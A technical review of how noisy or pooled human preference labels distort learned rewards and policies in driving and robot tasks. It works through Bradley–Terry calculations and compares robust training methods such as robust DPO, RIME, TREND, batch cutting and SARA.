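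But the sample is too small to show this. The human labels for the pen task cover only 100 pairs, and guessing on that many gives a contradiction rate between 40% and 60% about 96% of the time. Both results fall within this range, so the labels may be unrelated to the reward. That could happen because the labellers guessed, because many pairs were near-ties, or because the labellers used a standard that had little to do with the benchmark's, in which case it would be wrong to call their disagreement with it "noise".

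Yang and colleagues tested the effect of noisy labels on tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. A script generated labels from the true reward, and the researchers then corrupted some of them at random. With 20% of the labels corrupted, their method still outperformed all the others. As the rate approached 50%, the scores of both methods they tested fell, and their method's lead shrank. They conclude that the quality of the human labels was the main limit on their method's performance in the pen task.

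The experiment doesn't support this conclusion well. Corrupting labels at random shows the effect of random errors, but not whether the human labels contained such errors. The amount of corruption is also unclear. The main text describes it as flipping labels, and flipping 50% of them at random would leave no information. According to the appendix, a corrupted preference became either the opposite preference or a tie. If each happened half the time, two-thirds of the remaining clear preferences would still be right at 50% corruption.

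The pen results are also puzzling. The method scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the reward even though most of its training labels contradicted that reward, while another preference method scored 4.5 and 14.4. The recordings may account for much of its performance, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiments with wrong rewards. Yang and colleagues chose other tasks for their main tests to avoid this problem.

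### What happens when tastes are pooled

Most methods in this field fit one reward or policy to everyone's labels. If 70% of people always prefer overtaking and 30% always prefer waiting, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward difference of log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. It would fit the same difference to the labels of one person who chose overtaking 70% of the time. A policy that maximises this reward always overtakes, as the majority prefers.

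When driving is compared on more than one trait, pooling labellers' preferences can produce driving that nobody asked for. For example, if three equally large groups of labellers each like a different two of three traits, a majority likes each trait, so the pooled result can have all three even though no group wanted that.

| | Driving at the speed limit | Following closely | Overtaking early |
|---|---|---|---|
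| Group A | Likes | Likes | Dislikes |
| Group B | Likes | Dislikes | Likes |
| Group C | Dislikes | Likes | Likes |

If each pair of clips differs in one trait, two-thirds of the labels favour the clip with that trait. A weighted sum fitted to these labels gives every trait a positive weight of log 2 ≈ 0.69. The resulting car drives at the limit, follows closely and overtakes early, so it is more aggressive than any of the groups wanted.

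Training a policy directly on comparisons can go wrong in a more dangerous way. Suppose there is debris in the middle of the lane. Half the labellers prefer steering 2 degrees left around it, and half prefer 2 degrees right. The policy outputs a single angle a, with positive angles to the right, and the log-probability of an action is the negative squared distance from a, as in PreSa. The difference in log-probability between steering left and steering right is

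−(a + 2)² + (a − 2)² = −8a.

Labels that favour left push a below zero, and labels that favour right push it above zero. The loss is lowest at a = 0, where the car drives straight into the debris. Adding comparisons in which everybody rejects driving straight doesn't help if equal numbers involve left and right, because their effects on a also cancel. A policy that can assign separate probabilities to the two swerves would avoid this problem. Another approach is to learn several rewards from the mixed labels. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) includes a method that does this using rankings.

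The closest evidence from driving comes from Koev's simulated car, which spent half its time stopped after training on a mixture of artificial drivers. However, the car learned from demonstrations rather than comparisons.

With real people, the effect of pooling depends on where their tastes differ. In Basu's later experiment, the learned weights for staying near the lane centre and keeping away from the road's edges varied widely between people, but the weights for speed and avoiding collisions were very similar. So pooling is probably less harmful for learning to avoid crashes than for learning where in the lane to drive.

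## How do wrong labels change the reward and the policy?

Random labelling errors shrink the differences in a learned reward. The largest differences, such as the one between a crash and an uneventful drive, shrink the most, so a policy trained on that reward accepts more risk for the same gain in comfort or progress. Consistent errors can reverse the reward, and collecting more labels doesn't correct them.

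### How random flips shrink a reward gap

Suppose segment A's total reward exceeds segment B's by Δ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller prefers A with probability σ(Δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Now suppose the labeller also presses the wrong key with probability ε, whatever the clips show. A label in favour of A can come from a labeller who prefers A and records it correctly, or from one who prefers B and slips. Its probability is

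(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

A method that ignores slips fits the gap that would produce this probability without them. With ε = 0.1 and Δ = 3, σ(Δ) is 0.953 and the probability is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.953 = 0.862. The fitted gap is therefore log(0.862 / 0.138) = 1.83.

| True gap | Fitted gap, 5% flips | Fitted gap, 10% flips | Fitted gap, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
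| 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.83 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 2.18 | 0.84 |
| Upper limit | 2.94 | 2.20 | 0.85 |

The fitted gap stays below log((1 − ε) / ε), because even the most obvious pair gets the wrong label a fraction ε of the time. As long as ε is below 0.5, a larger true gap still gives a larger fitted gap, but the proportions between gaps change. For example, a true gap of 6 is 12 times as large as one of 0.5, but with 10% of labels flipped, the fitted gap is only 5.5 times as large.

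Labellers who are merely less decisive don't cause this harm. If they were half as sensitive to reward, they would prefer A with probability σ(Δ/2). Every gap in the learned reward would halve, but the policy would make the same choices.

The table treats each pair separately, but a single reward has to fit all the pairs, and the shrunken gaps are inconsistent with each other. Suppose a crash is 3 worse than a near miss, which is 3 worse than a safe pass. With 10% flips, the shrunken gaps for these two comparisons add up to 3.67, but comparing the crash directly with the safe pass gives a gap of only 2.18. The fitted gap falls between these values, depending on how many labels of each kind there are. With a rigid model, such as a weighted sum of features, these conflicts can change the order of segments that are nearly tied.

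### What this does to a driving decision

Suppose the reward for harsh braking is 0.5 lower than for a smooth pass, and the reward for a crash is 6 lower. The car can brake harshly and avoid all risk, or hold its speed and crash with probability p. Braking is better when 6p is more than 0.5, or when p is above 8.3%. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the fitted reward gaps shrink to 0.40 and 2.18, so the car brakes only when the risk is above 18%.

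A crash penalty of 6 is modest. If the true penalty were 50, the car should brake at any risk above 1%, but the fitted penalty would still be about 2.20 and the car would wait until the risk reached 18%. At this flip rate, direct comparisons between crashes and safe drives carry almost no information about how bad a crash is.

Perfect labels don't determine the size of the crash penalty either, because they put no upper limit on it. Randomly flipped labels produce a definite estimate that is much too small. I think this is worse, because the estimate can be mistaken for a measurement.

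### Why the most obvious pairs suffer most

The upper limit also follows from how strongly each label affects the fitted gap during training. The less likely a label is under the model, the stronger its effect. If the model already favours A by a gap of d, a correct label raises the gap with a strength of 1 − σ(d), and a wrong one lowers it with a strength of σ(d).

| Fitted gap | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a wrong label | Ratio |
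|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 403 |

With 10% of labels flipped, there are nine correct labels for each wrong one, and their pulls balance at a reward gap of 2.2. Keeping the gap at 6 would require an error rate of about one in 400. Rajaram and colleagues derive the same ratio of a wrong label's pull to a correct label's, and point out that it becomes very large when the reward difference is large. A wrong label's pull never exceeds 1, but at large gaps a correct label has almost none.

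### Small datasets

The formula describes an average over many labels, but real datasets usually have one label per pair, and few pairs include a crash. For example, a dataset might have only five pairs that contrast a crash with an uneventful drive, and each label might have a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Wrong labels among the five | Probability | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | Grows without limit |
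| 1 | 33% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.41 |
| 3 or more | 1% | Negative, so crashing looks better |

This calculation assumes that the model treats the five crashes alike. A flexible network may memorise the wrong label by using a detail that distinguishes the mislabelled pair, such as the colour of the lorry. It then learns to reward hitting that particular lorry, and further training reinforces the error.

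Hejna and Sadigh varied how long they trained an explicit reward model and found that training it for too long or too briefly made the policy worse. They also note that many projects stop training once the reward model reaches a set accuracy on its training labels, because labels are too scarce to hold some back for checking. If 10% of the labels are flipped, a perfect reward model would agree with only about 90% of the labels, so a model could reach a 95% target only by memorising some of the wrong ones.

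### Why more labels don't remove a bias

More labels bring the fitted gap closer to the value in the first table if the errors are random slips, but closer to the wrong answer if they come from a consistent bias. For example, labellers may approve of overtaking on a blind bend because nothing happened to be coming. If overtaking is really 1 worse than waiting, but seeing the harmless outcome makes it look 1.5 better than it is, the labellers judge as if overtaking were 0.5 better, and 62% of them choose it. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 cuts the standard error of the fitted gap from about 0.21 to about 0.02, but the gap still favours overtaking.

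*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result for language models, in which systematic calibration errors barely affected reward models but random errors did affect them. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher, accuracy was 76% when half of the training labels were arbitrary and 53% when all of them were, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, a calibration error presumably changes how strongly a labeller prefers an answer, not which answer they prefer, so it is much milder than the bias about blind bends. The benchmark also measures only ranking, so it can't detect when a reward model ranks answers correctly but has lost the large differences between their rewards.

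### One wrong label in three methods

In the earlier pair, the car either keeps its gap to the vehicle ahead or closes up. Keeping the gap has a reward of 1.10 and closing up has 0.15, so under the model the labeller chooses keeping the gap with probability 0.72. If the labeller means to choose it but presses the wrong key, an update with a step size of 1 lowers the reward for keeping the gap by 0.72 and raises the reward for closing up by the same amount.

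In an explicit reward model, the rewards become 0.38 for keeping the gap and 0.87 for closing up. Reinforcement learning then adds the discounted values of the next states, 0.90 and 1.35, to give Q-values of 1.28 and 2.22, so the policy now favours closing up. The error also spreads to earlier actions. If a state's value is the Q-value of its best action, this state's value rises from 2.00 to 2.22. The Q-value of the action that led here then rises by 0.20, and that of the action before it by 0.18, so the policy more strongly favours actions that put the car in a position to tailgate.

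In IPL, the label changes the Q-values directly, from 2.0 and 1.5 to 1.28 and 2.22, which is the same result. Hejna and Sadigh argue that prediction errors in two-stage methods cascade from the reward to the Q-function and then to the policy, and that IPL avoids this because it has no reward network. Their argument applies to errors that the reward network introduces, but a wrong label changes which reward fits the data best, so IPL does not protect against it.

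In IPL, a wrong label can also affect correctly labelled pairs during training. Suppose a wrong label on another pair raises the value of the state that follows keeping the gap from 1.0 to 1.5. The implied reward for keeping the gap falls from 1.10 to 0.65, and the predicted probability of the correct label drops from 0.72 to 0.62. Later updates have to raise the Q-value for keeping the gap to correct this. With an explicit reward model, the rewards for this pair would not depend on the value of the next state. IPL's dependence on that value may worsen its known instability when labels are noisy, but Hejna and Sadigh did not test it with flipped labels.

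DPO has no Q-function, so a wrong label doesn't spread to earlier decisions in this way. Its effect depends on β. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, training made waiting behind the lorry three times as likely as squeezing out, but the margin was only 0.11. At that margin, a wrong label pulls just 1.1 times as hard as a correct one. If many labels cover this choice and 10% are wrong, the pulls again balance at a margin of 2.2. With β = 0.1, that makes waiting about 3.5 billion times as probable as squeezing out, so the policy still strongly favours the choice that most labels prefer.

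A wrong label is most dangerous for DPO when it is the only label on a choice. The loss then keeps falling as waiting disappears from the planner's output. Only correct labels on similar scenes, or stopping training early, would limit the damage. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much a fall in its loss raises the expected reward. When some labels are wrong, part of the fall in loss comes from fitting those labels.

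### Which method copes best?

No published experiment appears to train an explicit reward model, IPL and DPO on the same flipped labels. In tests on language models, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found DPO to be one of the two methods most sensitive to flipped labels, but all the methods it tested train the policy directly on preferences. On robot tasks, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* shows that policies trained with an explicit reward model succeed less often as the flip rate rises from 0 to 30%, but it doesn't compare them with IPL or DPO.

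Rajaram and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the human labels for simulated robot tasks and trained several methods, including their own, SARA. The others included Preference Transformer, which learns an explicit reward, and Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO), which learns to predict the labels and then trains a policy on those predictions. The table averages their scores over the six main tasks.

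| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | DPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 69.5 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 51.7 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the explicit method lost 20% of its score and the direct method, DPPO, lost 26%. I wouldn't read much into the difference. Most of DPPO's drop at 20% flips comes from one Hopper task, where its score fell from 100 to 29, then rose to 55 at 40% flips. On one Walker task, DPPO scored 108.7 with the original labels and 108.6 with 40% of them flipped, so its performance probably depended mostly on the recordings, as in the earlier experiments with wrong rewards.

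Preference Transformer's results on the same Walker task show the reward failing well before the policy does.

| Labels flipped | Correlation of learned and true reward | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 109.7 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 109.9 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 109.4 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 93.7 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the learned reward correlated only weakly with the true one, yet the policy scored as well as before. Someone who checked only the policy would have concluded that the labels were fine. The correlation is a strict measure, because it compares rewards at single steps, while the labels apply to whole segments. But that does not easily explain why the correlation fell steadily as more labels were flipped.

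The rows marked 0% still include some wrong labels, because people made the original ones. If 15% of those were wrong, flipping a random 10% of all the labels would raise the error rate to 22%.

### Simulated labellers with different faults

Random flips are only one kind of labelling error, and real people don't reveal which kind they are making. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that uses simulated labellers, each of whom knows the true reward and departs from it in one specified way.

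| Labeller | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Copies the oracle but reverses 10% of its answers |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
| Equal | Calls near-ties equal |

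The myopic labeller gives the last ten steps of a 50-step segment 65% of the total weight. A driving labeller like this would penalize a car only slightly for cutting in at the start of a clip if the rest was smooth.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms with explicit reward models, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten training runs each. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE first explores without any labels, and later rescores all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly with the mistake and stochastic labellers. On the four-legged walking task, the skip and equal labellers were more useful than the oracle, which has to name a winner even when the two options barely differ.

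The stochastic labeller's results are more surprising because this labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With unlimited labels, the reward model should therefore recover the right reward differences. The harm probably comes from having too few labels, at most 2,000 in the walking tasks. Noisy labels can thus worsen an algorithm's performance even when its assumptions about the labeller are correct.

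Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces the training targets of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, and found only marginal gains. This may be because smoothing discourages the network from memorising individual labels but, according to the flip formula, also lowers the upper limit on the fitted gap. With 10% flips, the average target for an obvious pair falls from 0.90 to 0.86, and the limit falls from 2.20 to 1.82. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for noisy preferences, defines its mistake labeller in the same way as Lee and colleagues.

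### How accurate must the model of the labeller be?

Flipped labels shrink the learned reward because the method assumes that the labeller never makes mistakes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much false assumptions about human behaviour can distort the learned reward. They considered learning from demonstrations, where the learner chooses the reward parameters θ that make a person's recorded actions most likely. They measured the error in the assumed model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour.

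When actions are continuous, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if the assumed model of human behaviour is almost right. For any degree of closeness we choose, there is a possible human whose behaviour matches the model that closely in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half its maximum possible value.

The proof relies on a very odd driver, who behaves exactly as the model assumes with one exception. If they cared only about speed, they would favour steering angles very close to 1.7 degrees a billion times as strongly as the model assumes. The band of favoured angles can be so narrow that it hardly changes the driver's overall behaviour. But if the recording contains an angle of exactly 1.7 degrees, the right conclusion is that the driver cares only about speed, and inference based on the assumed model would miss this. Hong and colleagues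 consider such a case unlikely in practice.

Their second result is more hopeful. It requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in θ, with a constant c that measures the curvature. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence.

With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the limit on the squared error is 0.04, so θ is typically off by no more than about 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the 0.2 by only 29%, to about 0.14.

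If we treat each label as the labeller's action, random flips break the condition. As a label becomes less plausible, its log-probability levels off at log ε instead of continuing to fall, so the curve isn't concave. The divergence also isn't small for the pairs that matter most. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.001 for a reward gap of 0.5 but 0.28 for a gap of 6. The favourable theorem therefore gives no assurance about comparisons with crashes.

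The experiments support the hopeful view for demonstrations. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted and overconfident people in small grid worlds, then used Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game. They trained a network to imitate ten real players, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this network, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily, and no small modelling error caused a very large error in the inferred reward. However, the experiments inferred only one unknown number, the position of the landing pad, while a driving reward has many.

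*Human irrationality* (2021), which includes a driving simulator, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Assuming that people are noisily rational when they are actually short-sighted made the inferred reward much worse. Knowing that they were short-sighted helped a great deal, even with the wrong estimate of how short-sighted they were. The two papers are compatible because a short-sighted driver can behave very differently from a noisily rational one, and the bound by Hong and colleagues allows a large error in the reward when the assumed model is far off.

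### Flipped labels in a driving simulator

The most direct driving evidence comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026). Its policy maximises a known reward while keeping the average safety cost below a limit. The method learns this cost from labels. For each pair of trajectories, a program that knows the true cost records which is better and whether each one is safe, and no people took part in the driving tests.

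Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, adds a "dead zone" to the loss, which pushes the cost of unsafe trajectories above a margin instead of just above zero. The baseline, PPO-BT, uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They argue that true safety costs have a long tail because one collision often leads to more. Training with the ordinary loss, they say, produces a more symmetrical distribution and so underestimates the average cost.

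Their results with clean labels show that a cost model can rank well and still produce an unsafe policy. In Button, a robot navigation task, PPO-BT's cost model had an accuracy of 82%, compared with 80% for PbCRL's. Yet the policy trained on it had a true cost of 50.8, above the limit of 40, while PbCRL's policy had a true cost of 37.5. Random flips would add to this problem, since they too keep the order of the estimated costs but shrink the large differences between them.

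Li and colleagues then flipped labels in two tasks. In Goal, a robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. In Block, a car has to get past a blocked stretch of highway. The table shows the 2-Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions. This distance measures how far one distribution has to shift to match the other, so lower is better.

| Labels flipped | Navigation, PbCRL | Navigation, PPO-BT | Driving, PbCRL | Driving, PPO-BT |
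|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

Li and colleagues attribute the slower decline in driving to the structure of highways, where lane lines and safe distances constrain the costs. The PPO-BT columns give this explanation little support. As flipped labels rose from 0% to 30%, the distance grew by similar factors, 1.9 in navigation and 1.7 in driving. The absolute increases differ much more, at 36.9 and 4.2, but the tasks use different cost scales, with limits of 20 for navigation and 0.1 for driving.

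Only PbCRL shows a large contrast, with growth by a factor of 4.9 in navigation and 1.6 in driving. In navigation, the dead zone gave it a big advantage with clean labels, and flipping 30% of the labels removed it. In driving, it had almost no advantage even with clean labels. If the flips also affected the safety labels, the dead zone may have caused some of the harm. For example, if a safe trajectory with a fitted cost of −1 is labeled unsafe, the wrong label pulls on that cost with a strength of 0.73 under the ordinary loss and 0.88 with a dead zone of 1. A better test of the highway explanation would use the same driving task with and without the lane-related costs.

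Li and colleagues report neither returns nor collisions for the policies trained on flipped labels, and the distance is a poor substitute for either. With clean labels, the two methods had nearly identical distances in the driving task, 5.9 and 6.0, but PbCRL's policy had a cost of 0.07, within the limit of 0.1, while PPO-BT's policy exceeded the limit. So we can't tell from a rise in distance to 9.4 or 10.2 how much more often the car would crash.

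## What reduces the damage from wrong labels?

Several methods greatly reduce the damage from random labelling errors by correcting the training loss, filtering out suspect labels, limiting each label's influence, or scoring behaviour by its similarity to everything labellers preferred. Researchers have tested these methods on text and simulated robots, but apparently not on driving. Asking labellers better questions can also prevent some errors, and a little evidence from driving simulators supports this.

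### Correcting the loss

Let L(w, l) be the ordinary preference loss for a label that names w as the winner and l as the loser. Label smoothing mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label:

(1 − ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w).

Smoothing makes the fitted reward gaps, which are already too small, even smaller. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, instead subtract the loss for the opposite label and rescale the result:

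[(1 − ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

They call the method robust DPO, although the same correction works for an explicit reward model.

Suppose the labeller prefers waiting behind the lorry to squeezing out, and the policy currently gives that preference a probability of 82%. The flip rate is 10%.

| Recorded label | Chance | Ordinary loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
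| Wrong | 0.1 | 1.70 | 1.89 |
| Average | | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The robust loss averages 0.20, which is what the ordinary loss would be if the label were always correct. This holds for any pair. If L is the ordinary loss for the correct label and L′ the loss for the wrong one, the average before rescaling is

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L − εL′] + ε[(1 − ε)L′ − εL].

The L′ terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2ε)L, and dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L. The robust loss is therefore unbiased if the designer knows ε.

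The drawback is that the loss varies more from label to label. In the example, its standard deviation is 1.5 × √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε), or 0.56 at a flip rate of 10%, 3.7 at 40% and 37 at 49%. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean ones, or 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. *ROPO* (2024), which concerns language models, reports that many studies have found error rates of 20% to 40%, so the number of extra labels needed could be large.

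Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews using 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them with flipped labels. DPO's average reward was 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with the flipped ones. On the flipped labels, label smoothing lowered the reward to 0.83, while robust DPO restored it to 0.99. With an explicit reward model, the average reward on the flipped labels was 0.78, which smoothing raised to 0.87 and the robust loss to 0.94. These conditions were favourable because the researchers had set the flip rate themselves and had removed near-ties from the data.

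The flip rate in the real dialogue data was unknown, so four values were tried and 10% was chosen. Robust DPO then improved the starting model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for smoothing. With a smaller model, the improvements were 24%, 22% and 18%, respectively.

### Where the corrected loss can fail

In driving, the main benefit of the robust loss would be a more realistic crash penalty. With the ordinary loss and 10% of labels flipped, the fitted gap between a crash and an uneventful drive stops growing at 2.2. The robust loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125, to the pull of every label. At a gap of 6, a correct label then has a pull of 0.1275 and a wrong one has a pull of 1.1225. With nine correct labels for each wrong one, the average pull still widens the gap slightly, by the same amount as with clean labels.

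This correction works only when there are enough labels for the errors to average out. If the only label on a crash pair is wrong, the extra 0.125 keeps pushing the reward in the wrong direction, however far the reward has already moved. Overestimating ε creates a similar problem. If the true flip rate is 10% but the designer assumes 20%, then 90% of labels on an obvious pair favour the safe clip, and the correction turns that into (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.6 ≈ 117%. No reward gap can produce a probability above 100%, so the fitted gap grows without limit.

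A single error rate ε can be right on average but wrong for individual labels. *RE-PO*, another paper on language models, points out that labels differ in reliability because annotators differ in expertise and sometimes receive inconsistent instructions. If labellers get 2% of crash pairs and 38% of subtle pairs wrong, setting ε to 20% for all pairs overcorrects the crash pairs and undercorrects the subtle ones. *DPO-PRO* instead penalises overconfidence where the preference signal is weak.

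A simpler correction puts the flips into the predicted probability. If d is the fitted gap in favour of the recorded winner, the loss becomes

−log[(1 − ε)σ(d) + ε(1 − σ(d))].

With enough labels and the right ε, this loss is lowest at the true gap. That is what training needs, even though, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, the loss's average differs from the clean loss. It also limits the harm from a wrong label on an obvious pair. At a gap of 6 with 10% flips, a wrong label produces a gradient of only 0.02, compared with 1.12 under the robust loss. However, correct labels also produce small gradients when the model is confidently wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test this loss, but it may suit driving better, since crash pairs are rare.

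### Filtering and reversing suspect labels

Another approach is to find the wrong labels and stop training on them. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label with a high loss early in training is more likely to be wrong. *RIME* uses this to sort labels for an explicit reward model. It keeps labels whose loss is below a moving threshold, reverses those whose loss is above 6.9 (a probability below about one in a thousand under the model), and sets aside the rest.

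The lower threshold is

−log ρ + 0.5ρ + β × (standard deviation of the losses),

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels trusted at the previous update. The first two terms come from a simple argument. If ρ is 0.5, the model gives every trusted label a probability of at least 61%. If correct labels generally do this well, a wrong label gets at most 39%, so its loss is at least 0.93. The last term allows for the policy reaching new situations that the reward model doesn't yet understand, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. With ρ = 0.5, β = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the threshold is 1.54. RIME then keeps a label with a predicted probability of 40%, sets aside one with 5% and reverses one with 0.05%.

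A reward model with random weights can't be used to detect wrong labels, so RIME first trains it to predict a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. The table gives average results for three robot tasks, measured by total reward for the two walking tasks and success rate for the button task.

| Task and number of labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 30% flipped, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
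| Two-legged walking, 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Four-legged walking, 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Pressing a button, 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

Filtering therefore doesn't remove the need for more labels. With the larger number of labels and 30% of them flipped, PEBBLE, the algorithm RIME builds on, succeeded at the button task 22% of the time. Label smoothing raised this only to 28%. Dropping up to 30% of the labels, starting with the highest-loss ones, raised it to 74%, close to RIME's 80%. RIME's advantage was larger on two-legged walking, where it scored 741 compared with 572 for dropping labels.

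RIME also worked with labels from real people. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels for teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward written by experts, but with RIME the robot still learned to do several backflips in a row, and RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

In driving, a high loss may mean that a label is rare rather than wrong. Suppose nearly all the labels penalise crossing a double yellow line, and a few correctly favour crossing it to pass a stopped truck. A reward model that has learned the general rule will have a high loss on those few labels, so RIME's filter may discard or even reverse them. RIME also has several thresholds, which are harder to tune without a set of trusted labels.

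### Using several models and a few demonstrations

A reward model that selects its own training labels can reinforce its mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models that select labels for each other. Each model passes the 60% of labels with the lowest loss to the next model in a circle. The models start from different random weights and see the labels in different orders, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

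With 40% of labels flipped on a hammering task, about 80% of the labels that TREND selected were correct. In a batch of 100 labels, that means keeping 48 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. The filter therefore removes most of the wrong labels but also discards a fifth of the correct ones.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The policy first learns to imitate them, and an imitation term stays in its loss during reinforcement learning. This gives it some guidance that doesn't depend on the preference labels. On three robot-arm tasks, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time with 40% of labels flipped, and it outperformed the other methods at 20% and 30% too.

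TREND needed both its label selection by three models and its demonstrations. On the button task with 40% of the labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely. Selecting labels with three models raised success to about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. PEBBLE and RIME did worse than TREND even with the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations don't explain the whole improvement.

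Huang and colleagues also tried labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model. On a drawer-opening task, 36% of the labels were wrong, and TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time. On the other two tasks, up to half the labels were wrong and TREND performed poorly, as expected of any method that relies only on agreement among labels. Driving demonstrations are easy to get, but one to three can't cover the range of traffic situations the way they can cover a simple task like pressing a button.

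### Limiting what one label can do

Hypothesis-space batch cutting allows for some wrong labels without having to identify them (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*). The algorithm starts with all the rewards a neural network could represent and uses each batch of labels to rule some out. A candidate reward gets one vote for each label it agrees with. If a batch has ten labels and the designer allows for up to 20% to be wrong, a candidate needs at least eight votes to be kept.

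Suppose two labels in the batch are wrong. The labeller's true reward agrees with the other eight, so the algorithm keeps it. If the algorithm required all ten votes, it would eliminate the true reward, and later labels couldn't restore it. A wrong label takes exactly one vote from a candidate however large the reward gap, whereas with the ordinary loss it has more influence when one option is obviously better.

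The table compares batch cutting with a reward-learning method based on PEBBLE. With the true reward, the scores were 149, 473 and 210.

| Task | Method | 0% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | PEBBLE-based | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
| | Batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 |
| Two-legged walking | PEBBLE-based | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
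| | Batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 |
| Humanoid standing up | PEBBLE-based | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 |
| | Batch cutting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 |

These results may overstate how well the method copes with real errors. Xie and colleagues flipped a random selection of labels within each batch and set the allowance to the true error rate, so the number of errors probably never exceeded the allowance. With batches of ten labels and an allowance of two errors, a person who is wrong 20% of the time will make three or more errors in 32% of batches, and each of those batches eliminates the true reward. Allowing for four errors lowers the figure to 3%, but then each batch rules out fewer rewards, and the method probably needs more labels. On the walking task, an allowance of 30% worked about as well as the true rate of 20%.

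Each vote depends only on which clip a reward ranks higher, so a reward that scores a crash 0.1 below a smooth drive gets the same vote as one that scores it 50 below. The size of the crash penalty therefore still depends on close pairs, in which one clip is riskier but makes more progress, and labellers are most likely to disagree about these pairs.

### Scoring by similarity to preferred behaviour

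SARA, Rajaram and colleagues' method, puts all the preferred segments in one set and all the rejected ones in another, discarding the record of which segments were compared with each other. One neural network turns each segment into a list of numbers, and a second combines the lists from many segments into a single summary. During training, SARA randomly splits each set in half and adjusts the networks so that the two preferred halves get similar summaries, while preferred and rejected halves get different ones.

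After training, SARA summarises the whole preferred set as a vector z*. If zₜ is the summary of a drive up to time t, the reward is

r = cosine of the angle between zₜ and z*.

A mislabelled segment has little effect if it doesn't resemble most of the other preferred segments. With 10% of labels flipped, about 90% of the preferred set is still correctly labelled. The reward doesn't have to fit each wrong comparison, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model it does.

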